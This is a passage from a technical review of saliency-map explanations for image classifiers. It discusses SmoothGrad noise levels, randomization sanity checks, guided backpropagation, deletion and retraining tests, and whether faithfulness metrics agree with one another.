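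| Deletion-test score of the maps, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The students placed the least trust in the network that was right most often. On both datasets, the network they rated highest makes about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images as the most accurate one. It is far better at resisting attacks, but the students couldn't see that from a map of an unaltered image. In the deletion test, a higher score means that the map picked out pixels the network needs. The three networks' scores are nearly the same on Fashion-MNIST and differ only modestly on CIFAR-10, while their ratings differ by more than a full point.

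In their comments, the students criticised the ordinary network's maps for "highlighting irrelevant pixels" and praised the smoothed network's because one "better matches the object". But nobody had told them which pixels were relevant to the network, so they could only compare the map with the picture. The speckled maps may have accurately shown a network that responds to scattered pixels, and the clean maps one that doesn't. The ratings would look the same in that case. They are good evidence about readability and plausibility, and Bhusal and Alam fairly present them as a study of perception. But they don't show which of several maps of *one* network is the most faithful, which is what a user has to decide when setting the noise level.

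### Training a model until its maps look right

Instead of choosing among the maps of a finished model, a developer can train the model until it produces maps that people like. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, did this with a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question and writes out its reasoning followed by an answer. They collected 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image that matters for the answer. During training, the model produces eight responses to a question and gets a reward for each, made up of one point for a correct answer, one for the right format, and the share of the saliency map that lies inside the box:

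$$\text{saliency reward} = \frac{\text{total saliency inside the box}}{\text{total saliency in the image}}.$$

The training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. The maps, which are not gradient maps, add up only the positive direct contributions of each image patch to the scores of the words the model writes. Gong and colleagues concede that these may not be the most faithful maps available, but they need almost no extra computation, which matters because training requires a map for every response.

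On questions held back from training, the average share of saliency inside the box rose from 19% in the original 7-billion-parameter model to 30% after training. A comparison model trained only for correct answers and format reached 25%, so much of the improvement came without any reward for the map. The saliency reward also seems to have improved the model's performance on its task. Across nine benchmarks, the model scored 1.5% higher than the comparison model, and a version trained on the saliency reward alone came within 0.6% of the full method.

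The benchmark results suggest that the training changed more than the appearance of the maps, but it also made them weaker evidence of what the model uses. Before the training, a map that fell inside the box was some evidence that the model was using the right part of the image. Afterwards, such a map partly reflects the training itself, because the reward would have pushed the saliency into the box by any available route. For example, the map counts only direct and positive contributions, so the model could keep using the background through indirect ones without lowering its reward.

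The match between map and box measures plausibility, because people draw the box around the evidence they consider relevant, although Gong and colleagues describe it as a measure of faithfulness. They tested the faithfulness of the map method separately, by deletion and insertion. Removing the 5% of pixels that it ranked highest lowered the model's normalised confidence in its own image descriptions from 100 to 71, compared with 76 for the next best method. The result is respectable, but it comes from the standard 3-billion-parameter model before any of the new training, so it doesn't show whether the maps remain as faithful once the model has been rewarded for them. Adding noise inside the box and outside it in turn would test this directly. If the training has made the model rely more on the box and less on the rest of the image, noise inside the box should damage the answers more than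 it did before training, and noise outside it should damage them less.

### Replies in defence of the eye

People have to choose readable maps, because an explanation nobody can read is useless. Readability by itself is a harmless criterion. If a user keeps the sharpest of eight maps regardless of what it shows, and sharpness is unrelated to whether the map marks the object, the likelihood ratio in the example stays at 3. In practice the two are hard to judge separately, because a recognisable outline of a dog is a large part of what makes a map of a dog photograph seem sharp. A readable map still needs testing, because smoothing makes the maps of different models look more alike, and some very readable maps look much the same after the model's weights are replaced by random ones.

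Another defence of choosing by eye is that speckle may be an artefact. If it is, a viewer who prefers the cleaner map is also choosing the more accurate one. This may well be right for the choice between a raw map and a lightly smoothed one, but it gives little help in choosing between noise levels of 5%, 10% and 20%, where each map can be clean and yet highlight something different. Smilkov and colleagues called their account of the speckle a conjecture and wrote that the sharpening could have other causes.

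The strongest counterargument is that users' expectations are often right. A network that classifies thousands of varied photographs correctly probably relies on the objects in them, so a map that marks the object is probably right too. Gong and colleagues report some support for this, since their model tended to answer correctly when its saliency fell in the right region. But if a user starts out 90% sure that the model relies on the object, a single map fixed in advance would raise this to 96%, while the best of eight independent maps would raise it to just under 92%.

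The user in this example will usually be right, but they had nearly all of their confidence before they saw the first map. If they present the chosen map as the reason for that confidence, they count their expectation twice, once when they pick the map and again when it reassures them. High accuracy is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because test photographs often come from the same source as the training photographs. If the wolves in both sets stand in snow and the huskies don't, a classifier that detects snow will score very well.

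## Readable maps that do not depend on the model

A clear saliency map can come almost entirely from the photograph rather than from what the network has learned. Randomization tests check for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and seeing whether the map changes. Raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps change, but guided backpropagation maps, which are some of the sharpest, barely do. Later work has shown that the result also depends on the images, the layers randomized and the method used to compare the maps.

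### Two ways to destroy what a network has learned

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed one test that replaces the model's weights and another that shuffles the training labels.

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues computed the map of an image with the trained network, then replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and computed the map of the same image again. They randomized one more layer at a time, down to the layer that receives the pixels, and made a new map at each step. The final network had the same architecture as the original but none of its learned weights. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

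The label test compares a network's maps of the test images with those of a new network of the same design, trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. The new network can only memorise its training images. It got more than 95% of them right, but did no better than guessing on new ones. If the map of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map would explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

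Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3 on ImageNet, randomized in 17 blocks, and on two small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, one convolutional and one fully connected. They ran the label test only on the small networks. They compared maps using SSIM, rank correlation with and without the signs, and a score based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record edge directions in each small square of a picture. To calibrate the scores, they compared the raw gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise, and all four scores averaged within 0.002 of zero.

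| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | Changes, but some edges remain | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected patches |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still marks the digit |

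The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts SmoothGrad as passing the weight test but notes that its map turns into a noisy edge drawing instead of pure noise.

Adebayo and colleagues give a medical example of guided backpropagation's failure. Its map for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from its map for a network with completely random weights.

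### Where the eye and the numbers disagreed

Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input appeared sensitive to the model's weights by one measure but not by others. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps was still high. The correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

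The three-pixel image with brightness (0.2, 0.9, 0) shows how this can happen. Suppose random weights replace the original ones.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original weights | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Gradient × brightness, original weights | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Gradient × brightness, random weights | −0.2 | 2.25 | 0 |

By absolute value, the two gradients rank the pixels in opposite orders, so their correlation is −1. After each gradient is multiplied by brightness, both rankings put pixel 2 first because it is bright, and pixel 3 last because it is black and its product is always zero. The correlation between the products is then 1, but it is −1 if the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on whole images, multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors. The image's structure dominated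 both products, especially for images with a black background, such as MNIST digits.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, recount a reply from Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who found that their method passes the weight test if the tester keeps the signs. This is a fair defence of the signed values, but someone who displays the map in absolute values, as is common for photographs, still sees the outline of a bird whether or not the network has learned anything about birds.

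### Why an untrained network can draw edges

Adebayo and colleagues compared several kinds of saliency map with the output of an edge detector and found that they looked strikingly similar. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest match, and they also changed least under randomization.

They traced the resemblance to the convolutional architecture. Their simplest network slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU unit and adds up the outputs. The gradient for a pixel is then

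$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl},$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 for a unit that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. In an even area, such as clear sky, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some units are on and others off, and the gradient changes.

A filter with arbitrary weights can mark an edge without any training. Suppose a filter with weights (1, −3, 1) is applied to a strip of six pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. In an even area of brightness $b$, the filter gives $-b$, so the unit is off. Centred on the last dark pixel, it gives $0.2 - 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.4$, so the unit is on. Centred on the first bright pixel, it gives −1.4, so the unit is off. Ignoring the ends of the strip, the gradient is (0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0), which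 marks the edge. A filter with weights (1, −1, 1) would switch on every unit and give a flat map, but a network with many random filters will have some that mark edges.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the same may hold for deeper networks. If so, it would explain why a SmoothGrad map of a random network looks like an edge drawing, since averaging removes the speckle that would otherwise hide the edges. Part of the crisp outline in a SmoothGrad map of a trained network may then come from the architecture and the photograph.

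A map that looks like an edge drawing can still depend on the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that learns which parts of an image to keep, and its masks can resemble the output of edge detectors. On 100 ImageNet images, masks from trained and fully random networks had a correlation of only 0.28, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

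An ordinary gradient passes backwards through a ReLU unit only if the image activated that unit. Guided backpropagation also requires the value coming back to be positive. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that this small change can turn the map into a copy of the image.

Their proof starts from a network with one layer of random filters and random weights from the filters to each class score. The raw gradient adds up the filters whose units are on, each multiplied by its class weight. These weights are as often negative as positive, so the result looks like noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative ones, and the remaining filters no longer cancel. A filter's unit is on only if the filter matches the patch of image beneath it to some degree. For random Gaussian filters $w$ with standard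 deviation $c$, the average over all filters, counting those that are off as zero, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}(w^T y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $y$ is the patch. The filters vary in every direction, but the variation at right angles to the patch averages out and leaves a scaled copy of the patch. Put together, the patches approximately reproduce the photograph. The class weights affect only the overall scale, because the average of their positive part is the same for every class. The map is therefore about the same whether the user asks for "cat" or "payphone".

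The averaging requires many filters relative to the size of the patch. With 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random network, while the raw gradient produced noise. Guided backpropagation also produced noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 units, where each unit receives the whole image.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. The first-layer filters have learned to respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The map looks more selective as a result, but which parts remain hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes of the same image, using 10,000 ImageNet images and VGG-16, a standard image classifier. With both trained and random weights, the average distance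 between the two maps was much larger for raw gradients than for guided backpropagation.

They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The raw map changed a lot, while the guided map hardly changed. This is weaker evidence that raw maps respond to the class, because raw maps of ordinary networks also change when a small alteration leaves the class the same. The comparison of two classes avoids this problem because it uses the same image for both.

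### Does the test measure the method or the task?

The digit is the only thing to highlight in an MNIST image. An untrained convolutional network may already respond mostly to the digit, so faithful maps of the untrained and trained networks could look alike. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that this confounds the weight test, and that ImageNet photographs, with one object in the middle, may have the same effect.

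They express the objection as a causal diagram. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so it links the network to the map by a route other than the saliency method. To block this route, they hold the image $x$ fixed and average over tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[A(x; M_t) - A(x; M')\big]\, \Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $A$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. If a method's maps for the trained and untrained networks match on ordinary MNIST but differ on another task that could include the same image, the method does depend on the network.

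Yona and Greenfeld built tasks for which they knew roughly what a correct map should show:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Raw gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
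- They paired small ImageNet pictures, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only the picture from the first group of classes, here the espresso, determined the label. After training to about 77% accuracy, both methods highlighted only the espresso. With an untrained network, they highlighted both pictures.

These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, which fits the analysis by Nie and colleagues, in which the trained convolutional layers determine which patches get through. But the results do not show that the map responds to the class, because a map that is identical for every class would still show only the espresso. The baboon never affects any label in the third task, so the network can learn to ignore it for every class. A better check would pair an espresso with a banana, both from the first group, and compute the map for each class.

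The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, so it also relies on visual comparison, which is safer than usual here because the target is known. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the corrected test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both pass it.

### Noise gets a perfect score

A program that ignores the network and prints fresh random noise each time would get the best possible result, because its maps before and after randomization have a similarity of about zero. Binder and colleagues prove that SSIM, rank correlation and squared distance all have this weakness. As long as the two maps are not negatively related, the scores are best when the covariance between them is zero, as it is for noise.

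A low similarity can therefore mean that the map depends on the weights, that it is noisy, or both. This ambiguity especially affects the raw gradient, because Bansal and colleagues got almost no rank correlation between raw gradient maps of ordinary networks just by adding noise to the image. A correlation near zero after randomizing the weights is therefore weak evidence that the map depends on them.

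For SmoothGrad, the similarity between maps from two runs on the trained network can serve as the benchmark. Randomizing the weights gives evidence that the maps depend on them only if the similarity falls below this benchmark.

### What survives randomization from the top

Binder and colleagues also object to starting the randomization at the output layer. After a few steps, the network consists of trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$, so its score is $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of grass, the score cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the grass dark before and after randomization. In their experiment on VGG-16 with random upper layers, lakes and grass stayed dark, while faces and the outline of a fish stayed visible.

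Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. Suppose every unit in one region of the last trained layer is at least five times as active as every unit in another region of the same size. If the next layer gets random weights and the strong region makes a positive contribution, their theorem implies that the weak region has at most about a 6% chance of contributing at least as much.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

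These objections help to explain a result from 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. Guided backpropagation did badly in the weight test, but it did better than the raw gradient and integrated gradients in a test that blurs the regions with the highest scores in a map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back to the pixels by dividing it among the units of each layer, showed the same pattern. Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should be used as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods.

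The point about surviving layers does not apply to guided backpropagation in a fully random network, which has no trained layers left. The method's maps still resembled the originals in that case, and the proof by Nie and colleagues offers one explanation. The problem with noise, by contrast, applies at every stage of the test.

### Later versions of the tests

Researchers still use the weight test, with various fixes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and reports rank correlation and the HOG score at full randomization. This only partly fixes the problem, because the proof by Binder and colleagues also covers rank correlation.

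*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two larger changes. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) averages the maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity score and measures how much more complex the map becomes when the weights are random, which avoids rewarding noise that was already in the map. But a more complex map need not mean the method is faithful. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation recovers fine detail that the trained network filters out, so its map might well become more complex.

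Researchers must choose how much of the network to randomize. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes only the last three layers of VGG-16 and finds that maps from one method, SplitLRP, have a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Because the lower layers remain trained, this is weaker evidence against the method than the same figure would be for a fully random network. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes layers in several orders to test a method that does not use gradients. For the fourth layer listed, the correlation was 0.92 when only that layer was randomized, but 0.02 when layers were randomized from the top down and −0.18 from the bottom up.

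The maps of trained and random models may resemble each other only because both resemble the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which is about models of weather and climate, compares a trained model's maps with those of five random models, and compares both with the input data, which should reveal whether this is the case. The product of gradient and input does well in these tests, but not on photographs. Results depend on the model as well as the method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), which compares several detectors, a smoothed form of guided backpropagation fails for one of them, Faster R-CNN.

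### What passing and failing establish

If a map looks the same with trained weights and with fully random ones, it cannot show what the network learned in training. It may still mark the right object, as a map of an MNIST digit usually will, but it would do so without any training. A failure on this test is evidence only about the kind of network and image tested. Chaszczewicz (2023) makes this point about Yona and Greenfeld's results in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, noting that a method that fails on one task does not necessarily ignore the weights on every task.

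Passing the two tests establishes less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient. Turning every raw gradient map upside down doesn't change the rank correlations in either test, because the pixels move in the same way in both of the maps being compared. The upside-down maps therefore pass whenever the originals do, even though they mark the wrong parts of the image.

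Passing the test also does not show that the noise level is right. In the two-pixel example, replacing the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 with random numbers $a$ and $b$ gives a SmoothGrad map of $(a,\ 12.1b)$ at 5% noise and $(a,\ 2.7b)$ at 10%. Both maps change with the weights, so both noise levels pass, even though the two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders under the original weights.

Choosing the noise level with the lowest similarity after randomization would not work either, because it would favour maps with more random error, which could be the raw map or a heavily smoothed map made from too few samples. Adebayo and colleagues do not state which σ they used for SmoothGrad and did not compare several. Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues repeated the tests across noise levels. Their results therefore do not show how strongly a SmoothGrad map depends on the trained weights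 at 5%, 10% or 20% noise.

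## What faithfulness means and whether it can be measured

A saliency map is faithful if it accurately shows what the model's output depends on, but an output can depend on a pixel in more than one way. A class score may respond strongly to a tiny change in a pixel but hardly at all to the pixel's removal, so a map can accurately show the effects of small changes without showing the effects of removal. Tests of faithfulness measure different kinds of dependence, which is one reason they often rank the same maps differently. For SmoothGrad, the noise level that scores best can depend on the test.

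### What a map should be faithful to

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They say the same of tests that rely on answers people supply in advance, such as boxes around the relevant part of a photograph. If the model's prediction is wrong, a faithful map may have to highlight areas outside the box.

They also reject tests that measure how much an explanation helps people with a task. In their example, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached those answers.

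According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the existing tests rely on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

All three assumptions can fail. Two networks can agree on every test photograph and still use different cues. The other two assumptions fail for the score $2\max(x_1, x_2)$, which depends only on the brighter of two pixels. Two nearly identical images can need different maps because a small change can switch which pixel is brighter, and how much one pixel matters depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some counterexample, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose some information. They would rather measure how faithful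 a method is for a given model, task or set of inputs than declare it faithful or not.

For a SmoothGrad map, the correct ranking of pixels also depends on the size of the change, so either order can be correct in the two-pixel example. There, pixel 1 raises the score steadily, pixel 2 adds a ripple, and both have a brightness of 0.5. Pixel 2 ranks first in maps with less than about 8% noise, and pixel 1 ranks first in maps with more.

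| Change to one pixel | Effect on the score, pixel 1 | Effect on the score, pixel 2 | Maps with the matching order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten by 0.01 | +0.005 | +0.020 | Less than 8% noise |
| Brighten by 0.2 | +0.100 | −0.076 | More than 8% noise |
| Replace with black (0) | −0.250 | +0.054 | More than 8% noise |
| Replace with dark grey (0.42) | −0.040 | −0.100 | Less than 8% noise |
| Replace with mid-grey (0.5) | 0 | 0 | None |

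The last three rows show different ways of removing a pixel. A pixel can't be left out of an image, so the tester has to replace it with another value, and here the choice of value determines which pixel appears to matter more. Both pixels are already mid-grey, so replacing them with mid-grey changes nothing.

Some researchers want a map to be faithful to the data and not just to the model. Suppose pixel 1 records an object's brightness plus haze, while pixel 2 records only the haze. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ cancels the haze, and its gradient is (1, −1). The map gives both pixels equal importance, although pixel 2 by itself carries no information about the object. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls inputs like pixel 2 suppressor variables and criticises gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and pixel-removal tests for assigning them importance. The criticism is fair if the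 user wants to learn which pixels are related to the object, but the map still describes the model correctly, because the output does depend on pixel 2.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. An insertion test restores pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a larger area is better.

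In the two-pixel example, replacing pixels with black takes the score from 0.25 to 0 and then to 0.054 if pixel 1 is replaced first, and from 0.25 to 0.304 and then to 0.054 if pixel 2 is replaced first. The areas under these curves are 0.08 and 0.23, so any map with more than 8% noise does better than the raw map. With dark grey as the replacement, the areas are 0.195 and 0.165, and the raw map does better. The test depends only on the order of the pixels, so it cannot distinguish a map at 10% noise from one at 15%.

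Another problem is that a photograph with a tenth of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the usual training set. If the score drops, the removed pixels may have been important, or the network may behave erratically on such images. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found signs of the second explanation, using a program that detects images unlike the training data. The program flagged 10% of the untouched CIFAR-10 test images, 64% of those with the top-ranked pixels removed, and almost 100% of those with only the top-ranked pixels left on a black background.

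They also compared the maps with a random choice of pixels. For most explanation methods, removing the 10% of pixels ranked highest lowered the score less than removing a random 10%, both on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The same happened with a network that looks for security flaws in program code. In one example, deleting the 20% of words with the highest raw gradients cut the score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% cut it by 88%.

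Random deletion may do so much damage because it scatters holes across the image and breaks up the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on. Deletion guided by a smooth map concentrates the holes in one place. If this is the reason, speckled maps have an advantage over smooth ones in deletion tests that is unrelated to faithfulness.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used breast MRI scans to test the effect of the replacement. Their classifier is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches and computes how much each patch should influence the others. This allows a cleaner kind of removal, attention masking, which blocks a patch from the computation without painting over it. They measured the area under the deletion curve for six sets of maps and for a random order.

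| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all six sets of maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, barely different from a random order. With attention masking, the better maps were far ahead of a random order. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their evidence for this is weaker at the top of the ranking, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places by less than the margin of error. The evidence is stronger that black patches shrink the gap between the maps and random removal. The study covers one classifier, which was right in only 57% of the test cases, and does not include SmoothGrad.

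### Removing pixels and retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. In their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), the tester computes a map for every image in the dataset, replaces the highest-ranked pixels in each image, and trains a network of the same design from scratch on the modified images. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy probably means that those pixels carried information about the class, and a larger drop indicates a better map.

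By this measure, raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and sometimes worse. SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient, and sometimes worse, despite needing many times the computation. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. A user who takes this test as the standard should therefore square the gradients before averaging them, but the result doesn't help in choosing the noise level.

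There is good reason not to use ROAR as the only standard, because retraining replaces the network that the map is supposed to explain. If the original network recognises horses only by a photographer's tag in the corner, a faithful map marks the tag. After the tester removes the tag from every image, the new network can learn to recognise the animal and be just as accurate, so the faithful map would get a bad score. A map that marked both the tag and the horse would do better, although the original network ignores the horse. ROAR measures which pixels carry information that cannot be replaced from elsewhere in the image, and these can differ from the pixels a given network uses.

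The new network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map traces a bird, removing its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, from which a network could learn to recognise birds. This would count against maps with clear outlines. ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the map for a particular photograph is faithful.

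### Infidelity and the size of the change

Deletion tests use only the order of the pixels. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure that uses the values, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). The tester subtracts a random change $I$ from the image $x$, uses the map $\phi$ to predict how much the score will drop, and compares the prediction with the actual drop:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^T I - [S(x) - S(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

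The prediction $\phi^T I$ multiplies each pixel's change by its entry in the map and adds up the results. Low infidelity is good. The tester has to choose how the random changes are distributed, and for SmoothGrad this choice settles the outcome. If the changes are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ in every pixel, the map with the lowest possible infidelity is the expected SmoothGrad map at noise level $\tau$. This follows from the result of Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad's entries are the slopes of the best linear fit to the score across the noisy copies. Infidelity is the squared error of such a fit. (It forces the fit to pass through the original score, but this does not alter the slopes because the noise averages to zero.)

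In the two-pixel example, all maps have the correct entry of 0.5 for pixel 1, so only the entry for pixel 2 matters. The table gives the infidelity multiplied by 1,000.

| Map | Entry for pixel 2 | Changes of 1% | Changes of 5% | Changes of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 2.00 | 0.0003 | 2.2 | 34.2 |
| SmoothGrad, 5% noise | 1.21 | 0.056 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| SmoothGrad, 10% noise | 0.27 | 0.286 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

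The raw map is almost perfect for tiny changes and by far the worst for changes of 10%. Users therefore can't use infidelity to find the best noise level in general, only the best one for the size of change they care about. Choosing a noise level this way is more honest than choosing the clearer picture.

Yeh and colleagues claim that smoothing can make a map both more robust and more faithful. They prove that if a map changes much faster than the score around an image, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Smoothing makes the map change more slowly and, under certain assumptions, also lowers its infidelity. They report that adversarial training also improves gradient maps in both respects.

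The middle column of the table supports the claim only up to a point. For changes of 5%, smoothing with 5% noise cuts infidelity from the raw map's 2.2 to 0.6, but smoothing with 10% noise raises it to 2.9. Robustness keeps improving as the noise increases, while faithfulness in this sense improves and then gets worse.

Infidelity depends on a map's actual values, so doubling every entry changes the result even though the picture looks the same after rescaling. Infidelity is not a sensible measure for SmoothGrad-Squared maps, because squared gradients have no sign and do not predict a change in the score.

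### The trade-off between complexity and faithfulness

Mehrpanah and colleagues view smoothing less favourably. In their account, a method such as SmoothGrad explains a smoother substitute for the network, called a surrogate, instead of the network itself. For SmoothGrad, the surrogate is the blurred class score. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of the original network and the surrogate, summed over the images. A larger gap means the map is less faithful to the original network.

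The raw gradient map has no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition, and any smoothing that alters the map makes the gap larger. In the two-pixel example, the gap at the image is 0 for the raw map, 0.62 at 5% noise and 2.99 at 10%. As the tester's random changes shrink, infidelity divided by the variance of the changes approaches exactly this gap. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers is therefore about the size of the change. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how faithfully a map describes the response to vanishingly small changes, and no map can improve on the raw gradient by that measure.

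To measure complexity, they treat the map as a picture and break it down into waves running across it. The expected frequency is the average frequency of these waves, weighted by their power $P$:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, P(\omega)\, d\omega .$$

Expected frequency is high for fine speckle and low for broad patches. They consider most surrogates inaccessible, so they estimate the gap as the difference in expected frequency between the raw and smoothed maps. They average the results over 1,000 images, first for plain convolutional networks on Imagenette and then for two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B16.

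| Network | Expected frequency, raw map | Expected frequency, SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional, smooth activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Mehrpanah and colleagues multiply all the figures by 10,000. SmoothGrad made the plain ReLU network's maps much simpler but also produced a large gap. It hardly changed the transformer's maps. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both ImageNet classifiers.

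The estimate is a weak proxy for faithfulness. A mirror image of the raw map contains the same frequencies, so its estimated gap is zero even though it marks the wrong side of the photograph. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it an advantage that shifting or rotating a map does not change the measure. That makes sense for measuring texture, but a saliency map is mainly meant to show location. A large estimated gap does show that smoothing has changed the map considerably, but a small one does not show that the map is faithful.

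Their more useful result is that when they trained the convolutional network with a rounded version of the ReLU, its raw maps became simpler than the SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary network. Someone still designing a classifier can therefore get cleaner maps without smoothing them afterwards, but this doesn't help with a network already in use.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's mathematical definitions in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* They note that there is often a trade-off between an explanation's accuracy about the model and its simplicity. They also found that researchers use the same words for different quantities, and that what one paper calls robustness another may call stability or even fidelity. A claim that smoothing helps or harms "faithfulness" is hard to assess without the formula used to measure it.

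### How far the tests agree

If all the tests measured the same property with some error, they would tend to favour the same maps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied three tests to four kinds of saliency map and a Sobel edge drawing, on all 10,000 test images. The first test removes the most relevant pixels first. The second removes the least relevant first, so a faithful map should leave the network's score almost unchanged. The third alters single pixels and correlates the effects with the map.

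The two deletion tests rank the methods in opposite orders. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, the product of gradient and input ranked best if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and worst if the least relevant were removed first. The edge drawing, which does not use the network, was one of the two best methods in the second test. They explain that the pixels an edge drawing ranks lowest lie in large areas of even colour, where replacing them removes little information. A map can therefore do well in a faithfulness test for reasons unrelated to the network.

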